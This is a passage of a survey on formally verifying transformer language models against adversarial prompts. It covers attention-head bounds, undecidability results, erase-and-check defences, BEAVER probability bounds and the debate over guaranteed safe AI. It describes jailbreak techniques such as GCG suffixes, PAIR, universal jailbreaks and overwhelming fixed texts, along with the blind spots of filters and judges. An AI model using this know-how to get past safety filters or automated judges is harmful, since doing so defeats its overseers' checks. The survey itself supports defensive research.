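The NP-hardness proof uses continuous ranges for the coordinates, but a prompt consists of tokens from a finite list. Ataei proves that if each position has its own list of candidate tokens, the exact worst case for a single attention head is quick to compute.

The method first fixes the candidate that supplies the query. Let hⱼ be the value of token j along the direction of interest. The output can reach a number λ if some choice of tokens makes

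exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − λ)

at least zero. With the query fixed, each term depends on one token only, so the program can pick the best candidate for each position separately. It repeats this test for different values of λ until it has found the highest output, and then does the same for every other candidate for the query.

A 20-token text with 10 candidates at each position has 10²⁰ possible versions, but the program needs to compute only about 1,900 scores between candidates for the query token and candidates for the other tokens. Even if every position could hold any token in GPT-2's vocabulary, about 5 × 10¹⁰ scores would cover all 10⁹⁴ prompts, and ordinary hardware can compute that many.

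This shortcut works for a head in the first layer, where each vector depends only on one token and its position. After that layer, each vector also depends on the tokens it has attended to, so the candidates at different positions are no longer independent. A list of all possible vectors at the last position could be as long as the list of prompts. The method can therefore find the highest output of one first-layer head over every 20-token prompt, but it cannot determine what the whole model will write.

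### Results on GPT-2

Ataei developed a bound for continuous regions that treats the products in a head together. It adds a variable for each product of two varying quantities, puts these variables in one large table, and requires the table to be consistent with some mixture of possible inputs. In the earlier example, where queries and keys have length at most 1, the bound gives the exact limit of 1/8 for the score, while separate planes give a limit of at least 8.

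Ataei tested the bound on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short texts. Every token's vector could move by a small percentage of its length just before it entered the head. The table shows how far each method's bound lay above the highest output a search found, as a percentage of the range over which the output moved. The figures are medians for heads that read five tokens.

| Largest change per token | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's bound |
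|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

At a change of 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the range of the output, so its bound is too loose to reveal much about what the head does. Ataei's bound is much tighter but slower to compute, taking a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds for five tokens.

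Keeping the query fixed tests the claim that the query-key product causes CROWN's larger error. With a fixed query, CROWN's error was about 4.5 times that of Ataei's bound at every size of change. With a varying query, the ratio was 8 for the smallest changes and 22 for the largest. A varying query therefore widens the gap, but CROWN is considerably looser even when the query is fixed.

Splitting the score ranges also tightened the bounds. In one test with changes of 1%, solving 24 smaller problems per head instead of one reduced the median gap between the bound and the best output found from 8.7% to 2.0% of the range.

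Each of these results bounds a single head's output in one direction, given small changes to that head's input. A proof about the next token would have to follow changes in the prompt through all 12 layers, including the feed-forward parts and the normalisations between them. Ataei lists this extension to many layers as future work.

### Errors across a whole block

Ataei also measured how CROWN's errors arise when a change passes through a full GPT-2 block to a head in the next block. The test isolated the nonlinear part of the computation, which is what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the original input. Adding up each operation's worst case separately would overstate this part by a factor of 140 in the median case. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as these sums.

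Layer normalisation gives a simple example of the problem. It uses the variance of a vector's coordinates, and GPT-2 small has 768 of them. If the vector can move only a limited total distance, one coordinate can move that full distance only if the others stay still. A method that bounds each coordinate separately allows all of them to move the full distance at once. Ataei calculates that this overstates the largest curved contribution to the variance by a factor of 767.

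When Ataei counted softmax as a single operation, 79% to 92% of the separate worst cases in these blocks came from the activation function in the feed-forward part and the products of attention weights and values. So in this test, neither softmax nor the query-key product was the main cause of the loose bounds. The test changed only one token and measured only the curved part, so the shares may differ for a complete model.

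The text and image experiments described above avoid some of these difficulties. The standard models in the BuFFeT tests normalise without dividing by the standard deviation, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's image classifiers have one block and no layer normalisation. The certified rates in these experiments may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work on an ordinary language model.

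### What no complete verifier can decide

The hardness results for a single head do not show how hard it is to verify a whole transformer over all possible texts. *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this question for transformers that read a text and return a number. The problem is to decide whether any input makes the output equal to 1. If 1 stands for an excluded output, any such input is an adversarial prompt.

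For one class of these transformers, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The proof uses a tiling puzzle that is also undecidable. Given a finite set of tile types and rules about which types may lie next to each other, the task is to decide whether some triangular area has a valid tiling with a given first and last tile.

Sälzer and colleagues turn each tiling puzzle into a transformer that reads a sequence of tiles, row by row. The first two layers compute the row and column of every tile. Attention heads then find each tile's neighbours, and the rest of the network checks the rules. The transformer outputs 1 only for a valid tiling, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a transformer can output 1 could also decide whether any puzzle has a valid tiling.

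The proof needs some assumptions that real models do not meet, and changing them changes the result. It assumes that texts can have any length, that the encoding of positions can represent sums that keep growing, and that attention uses hardmax, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score.

| Text length | Numbers in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
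| Unlimited | Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Limited | Any computable operations | Decidable, but at least NP-hard for the class above |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, repeating position encoding | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, general position encoding | NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME contains the problems whose proposed solutions can take exponential time to check. It has been proven that no polynomial-time method solves every case of a NEXPTIME-hard problem, while for NP-hard problems this is only widely believed. The problem with a limited text length is also NEXPTIME-hard if the limit is written in binary, because a limit of a million then takes only 20 bits to write.

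The undecidability result does not apply to chatbots, because they have a maximum context length and use fixed-precision numbers. The theorems are also about encoders, which process a complete text at once, while a chatbot generates its reply one token at a time.

These results apply to methods that must handle every transformer in a class, including those built to encode puzzles. A particular trained model may be much easier to verify, and a model that always refuses is trivial to verify. Sälzer and colleagues also note that existing verifiers for transformers are incomplete. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" on the hard cases, so the theorems do not prevent it from proving useful properties of some models.

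## What has been proved about prompts to language models

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose chat model has no adversarial prompts. Researchers have proved narrower statements by restricting the inputs, the size of the model or the property being proved. The methods below apply to actual token strings, unlike verifiers that certify regions of embedding space, which may contain few real texts.

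### Replacing words from a list

An early proof of this kind concerns classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved for many individual reviews that the label stays correct whichever words an attacker replaces, provided that each replacement comes from a list of up to eight words similar in meaning to the original. A language model removes replacements that would make the text much less natural. Because the choices for each word multiply, the median review in the test collection has 10³¹ versions and the largest has 10²⁷¹, too many for any program to try.

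The verifier uses interval arithmetic. For each position in the text, it draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the word options, then computes limits on the network's values layer by layer. These limits can be too wide because the box also contains points that match none of the options. Suppose three options have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the network subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The result is 0 for every option, but the box allows anything from −2 to 2. Jia and colleagues reduce this error by training an extra layer that transforms the vectors before the verifier draws the box. If that layer outputs the sum and the difference of the coordinates, the options become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and the difference is 0 everywhere in the new box.

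They also trained the classifiers to be easy to verify, by minimising a weighted mix of the ordinary loss on the original text and the upper limit that interval arithmetic gives for the loss under the worst substitution. When a search program chose the substitutions, normally trained classifiers labelled 8% of film reviews correctly. Training on examples of altered text raised this to 35%, and training with the upper limit raised it to 75%. At most 75% of reviews can therefore be proved safe from every substitution, because the search produced a wrong label for the rest.

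The limits take little compute to find, since they require only forward passes through the network. But the networks were small, with hidden layers of about 100 numbers, and the method did not carry over to BERT. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals between the limits grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use. *SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by estimating its certificates from 5,000 random draws instead of tracing limits through the network, so the certificates hold with high confidence rather than certainty.

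All these guarantees apply to a classifier's label, not to a generated reply. They also don't cover attacks that add a word, rephrase a sentence or use a synonym missing from the list.

### Adding tokens to a harmful request

A GCG suffix leaves the harmful request unchanged, so a filter given only the request might still recognise it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, in a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure erases up to d tokens from the received prompt in every permitted way, then runs a safety filter on the original and each shortened version. If the filter labels any of them as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

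If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request P, one of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and leaves P. This proves that if the filter labels P as harmful, erase-and-check rejects P with any addition of up to d tokens. The guarantee covers all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes in GPT-2's vocabulary, because the procedure discards the suffix without analysing it.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the procedure makes 21 checks, one of the full prompt and one for each number of erased tokens from 1 to 20. If the attacker may insert up to 3 tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every choice of 3 or fewer tokens. For a received prompt of 40 tokens, including any the attacker has added, that makes

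1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701

checks. The same calculation gives the other numbers for a 40-token prompt.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 checks | 21 checks |
| In one block anywhere | 118 checks | 611 checks |
| Anywhere, separately | 10,701 checks | about 619 billion checks |

Kumar and colleagues measured the running time with a filter based on DistilBERT, a small language model. When the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, checking a prompt took 4.6 seconds for up to 4 added tokens and 28 seconds for up to 6. They also tried faster versions that check only some of the erasures. One checked 30% of them and still caught more than 90% of the GCG suffixes in the test, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the erasure that would have exposed the request.

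The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, whatever the attacker adds within the limit. This rate was 92% on 520 requests for a filter based on Llama 2, and 100% on 120 requests for the DistilBERT filter. By the rule of three, 120 successes out of 120 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests. The filter itself does not have to be robust. When the DistilBERT filter ran alone, GCG made it miss every harmful request by adding only 12 tokens, but no suffix within the limit can do this to erase-and-check.

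The procedure also needs a low rate of false alarms, and each extra check is another chance for one. Some false alarms come from the erasing itself, since removing the end of a question about how to build a bomb shelter can leave a request to build a bomb. In tests on safe prompts with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% and the DistilBERT version 98%. The DistilBERT version accepted 99.2% when it erased up to 6 tokens anywhere, probably because its training had included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

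The guarantee does not cover a request that an attacker has reworded or encoded, because no erasure then restores the original wording. Since encoded requests are not covered, the procedure does not conflict with the proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some models, every fast filter fails. The certificate also applies only to the filter's decision, not to the language model behind it. If the filter misses a plain harmful request, only the model's own training can prevent a harmful reply.

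### Fixed text that makes the rest irrelevant

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) studies a stronger kind of statement, about every possible continuation of a text. The paper's program takes a trained model, a fixed text s, a final token q and a length n. If it returns "overwhelmed", the model's most likely next token after s + t + q is the same for every string t of up to n tokens.

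The program first computes an upper limit W on how far t can change any of the model's logits, the scores from which the model calculates next-token probabilities. It then runs the model once on an arbitrary t and measures the gap between the two highest logits. If W is less than half the gap, changing t cannot change the most likely token. For example, if the two highest logits are 10 and 4 and no logit can move by 3 or more, the highest stays above 7 and all the others stay below 7.

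The limit W is small when the fixed text receives nearly all the attention. Suppose the fixed text has 500 tokens and the exponential of each token's score is at least 1, while t has 20 tokens with exponentials of at most 2. The tokens of t then receive at most 40/540, or 7.4%, of the attention. With only 50 fixed tokens, the tokens of t could receive up to 44%. The program combines this share with limits on the normalisation and feed-forward parts. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the length of s and the cube of the length of t, rather than exponentially as it would if it tried every t.

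This proof holds for all inputs of the stated form, including any produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not depend on a list of synonyms, a filter or a random sample.

The proof shows that the output stays the same, not that it is acceptable, so it is not a safety proof. If the model's next token after s begins a harmful reply, the proof guarantees that nothing in t will prevent it. Stambler and colleagues suggest that attackers could use texts like s as jailbreaks, by making a model ignore part of its system prompt. If a developer found a system prompt that overwhelmed the model and always led to a refusal, the reply would begin the same way for every user, as with the model that always answers "I don't know". A useful guarantee would have to exclude harmful outputs while letting harmless ones vary.

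The tests were also much narrower than the theorem. Stambler and colleagues trained a single-layer model with embeddings of 512 numbers on news articles. They ran only a specialised version of the program, in which t must be a reordering of one known passage. This makes the proof easier because the normalisation in their model depends on which tokens are present, not their order. One passage was a quotation from *Hamlet*, whose 24 words have about 4 × 10²¹ distinct orderings. The program found fixed texts for which none of these orderings changes the next token. The fixed texts were up to 500 tokens long, and the limit W dropped sharply at around 180 and 350 tokens.

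These proofs cover one token under greedy decoding. The program can cover a longer reply by adding each generated token to the fixed text and running again. This kept working for the *Hamlet* passage when the fixed text was random or repeated the words "what is it". The proof failed after a few tokens for a longer passage from Hemingway and for fixed texts from news articles. Stambler and colleagues say the method extends to models with several layers, but the bounds it gives for them are too loose to be useful.

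### One prompt and all its replies

Other researchers fix the prompt and prove something about the replies. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that computes two numbers, P_LB and P_UB, such that

P_LB ≤ P ≤ P_UB,

where P is the probability that a reply to the given prompt obeys a given rule. The reply has a maximum length, and the model draws it at temperature 1, which means without sharpening or flattening the probabilities. The rule can be any deterministic program that reads the complete reply.

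BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished reply, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and adds the extended replies to the tree. It checks each complete reply against the rule. Suppose the replies checked so far that follow the rule have a total probability of 0.80, and those that break it have a total of 0.12. The remaining 0.08 belongs to replies that could follow or break the rule, so P, the probability that a reply follows the rule, is between 0.80 and 0.88. These limits are valid whenever the program stops, whereas Wu and Hilton's estimates of the probability of rare outputs can be too low. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploring the tree can check every reply above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

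They call a prompt risky if they can prove that P is below 0.9, and safe if they can prove that it is at least 0.9. If the threshold ε in the definition of an adversarial prompt is 10%, risky prompts are therefore adversarial and safe prompts are not. They tested five open models on 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined a base request with a system prompt designed to produce bad behaviour, and replies in the two tasks below were limited to 32 tokens.

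| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion parameters, so BEAVER works on far larger models than the other methods in this section. It can do this because it uses only the network's next-token probabilities and doesn't have to bound the computations inside. Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a version that samples replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as this version did, with less than a quarter of the model runs,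 partly because a repeated reply adds no information.

A safe verdict still allows one reply in ten to break the rule. To prove that at most one in a million does, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, an average of 22% remained unresolved, partly because the program skips the least likely tokens at every step and counts their probability as unresolved. Longer replies make the problem worse because the number of branches grows with each token. Yet 32 tokens are far too few for a set of instructions.

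Reasoning models are harder still because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each prompt and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. In the code task, some chains contained draft code that obeyed the rule, so a developer who read only the reasoning would miss any violation in the answer. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in another, they proved that the answer had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule.

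Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built a similar tree earlier but treated unlikely tokens differently. At each step, their program LLMCHECKER keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or it has kept a maximum number of them. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that it does not explore. A standard model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for systems that move between states at random, then calculates, for example, how likely the text is to become biased within the next L tokens.

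The answer is exact for the part of the tree that the program kept, but that part shrinks quickly. If the program keeps exactly 90% at every step, it covers 35% of the probability after 10 tokens and 12% after 20. A result of zero after 20 tokens therefore means that no biased text occurs among the replies it kept, but the other 88% of the probability is unchecked. Adding the unexplored probability to the result, as BEAVER does, would give a valid upper limit, but after 20 tokens that limit would be at least 88%.

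A result from either program covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts, 32 at a time, in just under 25 minutes, or about five seconds per prompt. At that speed, checking every two-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary would take about 400 years.

### Prompts drawn from a distribution

Researchers can extend results beyond single prompts by drawing a random sample from a stated distribution and calculating a confidence interval, using the same kind of reasoning that gives the rule of three. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 prompts per task. They proved the result for each prompt, so only the step from the sample to the distribution is statistical. For every model tested, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky, with 95% confidence, meaning the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. For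 insecure code, the lower limit was at least 27% for every model.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. The user defines a graph whose nodes might be questions and whose edges link related ones. A program then picks random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. A path through the graph gives a conversation with several turns, so the method can also cover attacks that unfold over multiple turns, if the attacker follows the paths in the graph. The prompts have to be independent draws from the same distribution. The language guarantees this, whereas a hand-written test script can easily get it wrong.

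Chaudhary and colleagues combined their language with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from their adversarial distribution. In another test, they described driving scenes to Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, and found that it had at most a 10% chance of giving a safe response for right turns in the rain.

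The main results from these two projects all certify failures. The same method could certify good behaviour, but only by showing that failures are rare. If BEAVER proved all 300 sampled prompts safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe prompts in the distribution would be about 1%.

### Every input to a very small model

For a small enough model, a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward part and about 8,000 parameters. A computer can try all 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs. They aimed to prove nearly as much with far less computation by using an understanding of how the model works, which is what research in mechanistic interpretability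 seeks.

The models use a simple method. The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest number usually dominates. The shorter proofs use this description, but they also compute how much the model's weights deviate from it and assume that the deviations always have the worst possible effect.

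One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses these to establish the model's behaviour on the rest. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fifth power. Other proofs also simplify the model's matrices.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
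| Trying every input | about 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Faster than cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifying two of the matrices | about 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs lose more because small deviations in different parts of the model seem to follow no pattern. Without a way to describe how these deviations combine, a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. Some of the simplified proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero for models that are nearly always right.

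A proven minimum accuracy limits how many inputs a model gets wrong but does not identify them. The 95.31% bound allows nearly 800,000 errors across the 16.8 million possible inputs. Testing every input showed that the average model gets about 13,000 wrong. If a wrong answer counts as excluded output, each of those inputs is an adversarial prompt. A proof of 100% accuracy would rule out adversarial prompts for this task, but the average model is not 100% accurate.

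*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. The automaton's state is a short list of numbers. It reads a text one token at a time and multiplies the list by that token's fixed matrix. Computer scientists have long had algorithms that decide, for example, whether two such automata always give the same output.

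The translation first rewrites attention as a running average. Suppose the tokens read so far have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 17.5, and the next token has a weight of 4 and a value of 30. The new average is 23.75, which can be computed without going back to the earlier tokens. (The published formula then divides by the total weight a second time, which appears to be a mistake.) The weights depend on the last token's query, which the recurrent version needs from the start, so each possible last token requires a separate version.

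In the second stage, the program fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to θ tokens long. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the model's output exactly on every text of up to θ tokens. If the rank is higher than r, an automaton with r states only approximates the output, and the theorem bounds its error.

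With GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, the table has about as many entries as there are four-token prompts, which is far too many to compute. The guarantee would cover only texts of up to two tokens, which are few enough to try directly. The translation would therefore help only if someone found a way to build the automaton from a small part of the table, which Agarwal and colleagues list as an open problem. They have not tried the method on a real transformer, and their theory covers a single attention layer without feed-forward parts, normalisation or information about token positions.

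### The guarantees compared

| Work | Inputs covered | Property | Largest model | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | One text with any listed word substitutions | The label stays correct | Small recurrent and attention-based classifiers | Proof |
| Kumar and colleagues | One harmful request with up to d added tokens | Erase-and-check rejects it | Llama 2, as the filter | Proof, if the filter recognises the original request |
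| Stambler and colleagues | In theory, any text of up to n tokens after a fixed text; in tests, reorderings of one passage | The next token stays the same | One layer, 512-number embeddings | Proof |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | One prompt | Probability that a short reply obeys a rule | 70 billion parameters | Proven lower and upper limits |
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb | One prompt | Probability of a text property among the likeliest replies | Models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families | Exact for the replies kept, nothing for the rest |
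| Chaudhary and colleagues | Random prompts from a chosen distribution | Probability of good or bad behaviour | Qwen3-4B in the privacy test | Statistical, at 95% confidence |
| Gross, Agrawal and colleagues | All 16.8 million inputs | Minimum accuracy | One layer, about 8,000 parameters | Proof |
| Agarwal and colleagues | All texts of up to θ tokens | An automaton matches the model's output | One attention layer, in theory only | Proof, with an error bound if the match is approximate |

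## Why the work is scarce and whether proof is attainable

Liu and colleagues wrote in their May 2026 paper on the transformer verifier BuFFeT that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". That fairly describes proofs that follow a computation through a transformer. Researchers have been more active in a related area, where they treat the language model as a black box and study only its replies.

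### How much research exists

Nobody appears to have counted the papers on transformer verification. In their overview, Liu and colleagues cite three papers that compute bounds and give one example of exact verification. They compared BuFFeT only with the 2020 method of Shi and colleagues, which they still call the state of the art. This makes the field seem to have progressed less than it had, because methods from 2021 and 2023 had already tightened some of the bounds. BuFFeT's test models only classify texts, and verifying a model that writes replies is even harder.

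*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026), by Newcomb and Ochoa, has the closest thing to a count. They searched for papers from 2020 to mid-2025 using terms that included "Large Language Model" and "Transformer", and kept 46 of the 916 results. The number per year stayed roughly steady. The networks in these studies are small or medium-sized, and the one chatbot study puts a monitor outside the chatbot. Newcomb and Ochoa leave language models to future research. Their review misses some relevant work because they excluded cybersecurity papers and did not search the proceedings of ICLR, the machine-learning conference where Shi and colleagues published.

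Chaudhary and colleagues list projects from 2024 and 2025 that use random samples of prompts to certify a model's replies statistically. These projects cover fairness, reading comprehension, harmful conversations and the choice of software tools. Other researchers have since added *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). The subject as a whole is therefore no longer "largely unexplored", though the phrase still describes proofs about every prompt to a full-size model. In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues presented their work only as a step "towards" verifying language models.

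### Obstacles that better algorithms could remove

Chaudhary and colleagues call verifiers that analyse a network's internal computation "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models. They argue that these verifiers do not scale, that their bounds become too loose, that they need weights companies keep secret, and that each new architecture needs its own verifier. Secrecy stops outsiders from verifying a model, but it does not stop the company that built it. New architectures add work but do not make a proof impossible.

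Scale and loose bounds are more serious obstacles. Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, and the winning tool struggled even with tiny vision transformers. Tighter bounds for attention would help. Current methods are very far from verifying a chat model, although the known hardness results do not rule out doing so for a particular one.

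Another obstacle is that a prompt has no natural region around it. Image verifiers can assume that a picture's label stays correct after a small change, but *Formal guarantees*, an unsigned set of notes on a talk by the computer scientist Gagandeep Singh, points out that noise added to text can easily change its meaning. For example, changing "with" to "without" in "take the tablets with food" reverses the advice.

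A ban on certain outputs needs no such region, since the same rule applies to every prompt. But the verifier then has to cover all prompts up to some length. This is again a problem of scale, which a sufficiently good algorithm could solve.

### What should count as harmful

Even with a faster verifier, a developer would still have to specify what to prove. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation, such as a user's allergy. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

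Misinformation raises similar difficulties. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. The developer also cannot know whether a user will post a model's reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to one person.

Researchers can still write a precise specification. An automated judge is a computable test, so "no prompt makes the model produce a reply that this judge labels harmful" is a mathematical statement. A verifier would have to analyse the model and the judge together. Even a successful proof would not rule out harmful replies that the judge misses, and FAR.AI's judge missed many successful attacks.

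Training can make the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a model can give 100 harmful replies and the judge recognises 95 of them. If the developer trains the model until the judge finds no harmful replies, the five it misses may remain. A verifier could then correctly prove that the model meets the specification, even though the model still gives harmful replies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at optimising.

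Developers can also try to learn the specification from human choices. But even unlimited data usually fits several accounts of what people value, and the learned account is itself a network that is hard to inspect. A conservative rule avoids these problems by prohibiting much more than the harmful outputs, as with the helpline that can give only 500 approved answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. A policy written in English and applied by an AI judge is at Level 2. A handwritten rule for a limited property, such as a ban on the word "purple", is at Level 3. Most claims about harmful replies currently rely on Level 2 specifications, but the proofs researchers know how to attempt need something closer to Level 3.

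### Quicker returns from attacks

Researchers may also prefer attacks because they produce results sooner. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from the money and time the work takes, not from asking researchers why they chose it. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, and each one proved that the model had such a jailbreak. The slower version of BuFFeT needed about 16 minutes to reach a result about one word in a six-layer classifier.

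Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of highly specialised work. Better algorithms would reduce this work. But attacking a new model will probably remain an easier way to learn something about it than proving its properties, because a single successful attack is enough.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within that world model. The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, and that limit need not be zero. Clark Barrett, one of the co-authors, also worked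 on Reluplex.

They start from the premise that testing cannot provide enough confidence when someone is trying to make a system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4%. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2023), a statement from the British research funding agency ARIA, likewise predicts that testing will be too unreliable for future systems and calls proof a "critical but underexplored" alternative.

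The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and sets Level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee. Tests and proofs of language models fit this scale roughly as follows.

| Level | What the verifier does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Cisco's 2,006 single prompts |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks |
| 4 | Chooses new inputs according to the replies | PAIR |
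| 5 | Also uses the network's internal values | GCG |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | BEAVER, for one prompt at a time |

Another premise is that accurate enough world models are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world's complexity doesn't rule this out, because a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower limit falls quickly as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the limit is only about 37% for 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that good world models can be built.

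They also expect AI to do much of the proof writing, which has become more plausible since 2024. Claude wrote the verifier Vibecheck, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that language models can write correct programs in the team's specification language without seeing examples. Models can help turn a stated rule into code, but that doesn't settle what the rule should be.

Singh and Chawla, in *Position* (2025), argue for using formal methods to guide a model's training and explain how it works, as well as to prove properties of the finished model. Jia and colleagues had already used formal methods to guide the training of small text classifiers. Singh also co-wrote, with Chaudhary, the paper that calls analysis of the internal computation incompatible with modern language models. The two positions are consistent if statistical certificates count as formal methods, but then "formal" no longer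 implies a proof about every input.

Dickson's main premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the computer's software was free of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

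He then argues that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus could not harm anyone, he says, engineers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Engineers are also far from being able to measure a body in enough detail to start such a simulation. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will solve the modelling and measurement problems in time.

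A commenter on the post objected that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They suggest machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens, which is a narrower goal than proving arbitrary DNA harmless. The objection is partly right, because their paper includes modest examples. But the paper also discusses assistants that need a broad definition of harm, and Dickson's doubts apply to those.

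For adversarial prompts, the disagreement depends on whether the specification concerns text or its consequences. A language model is software and its replies are strings, so "no prompt makes this model print this password" is a claim about symbols. Proving it doesn't require simulating a human body, and none of Dickson's first four arguments rules out such a proof. His arguments are strong against proving that "no prompt makes this model help someone cause harm", because that claim concerns what happens after a person reads the reply.

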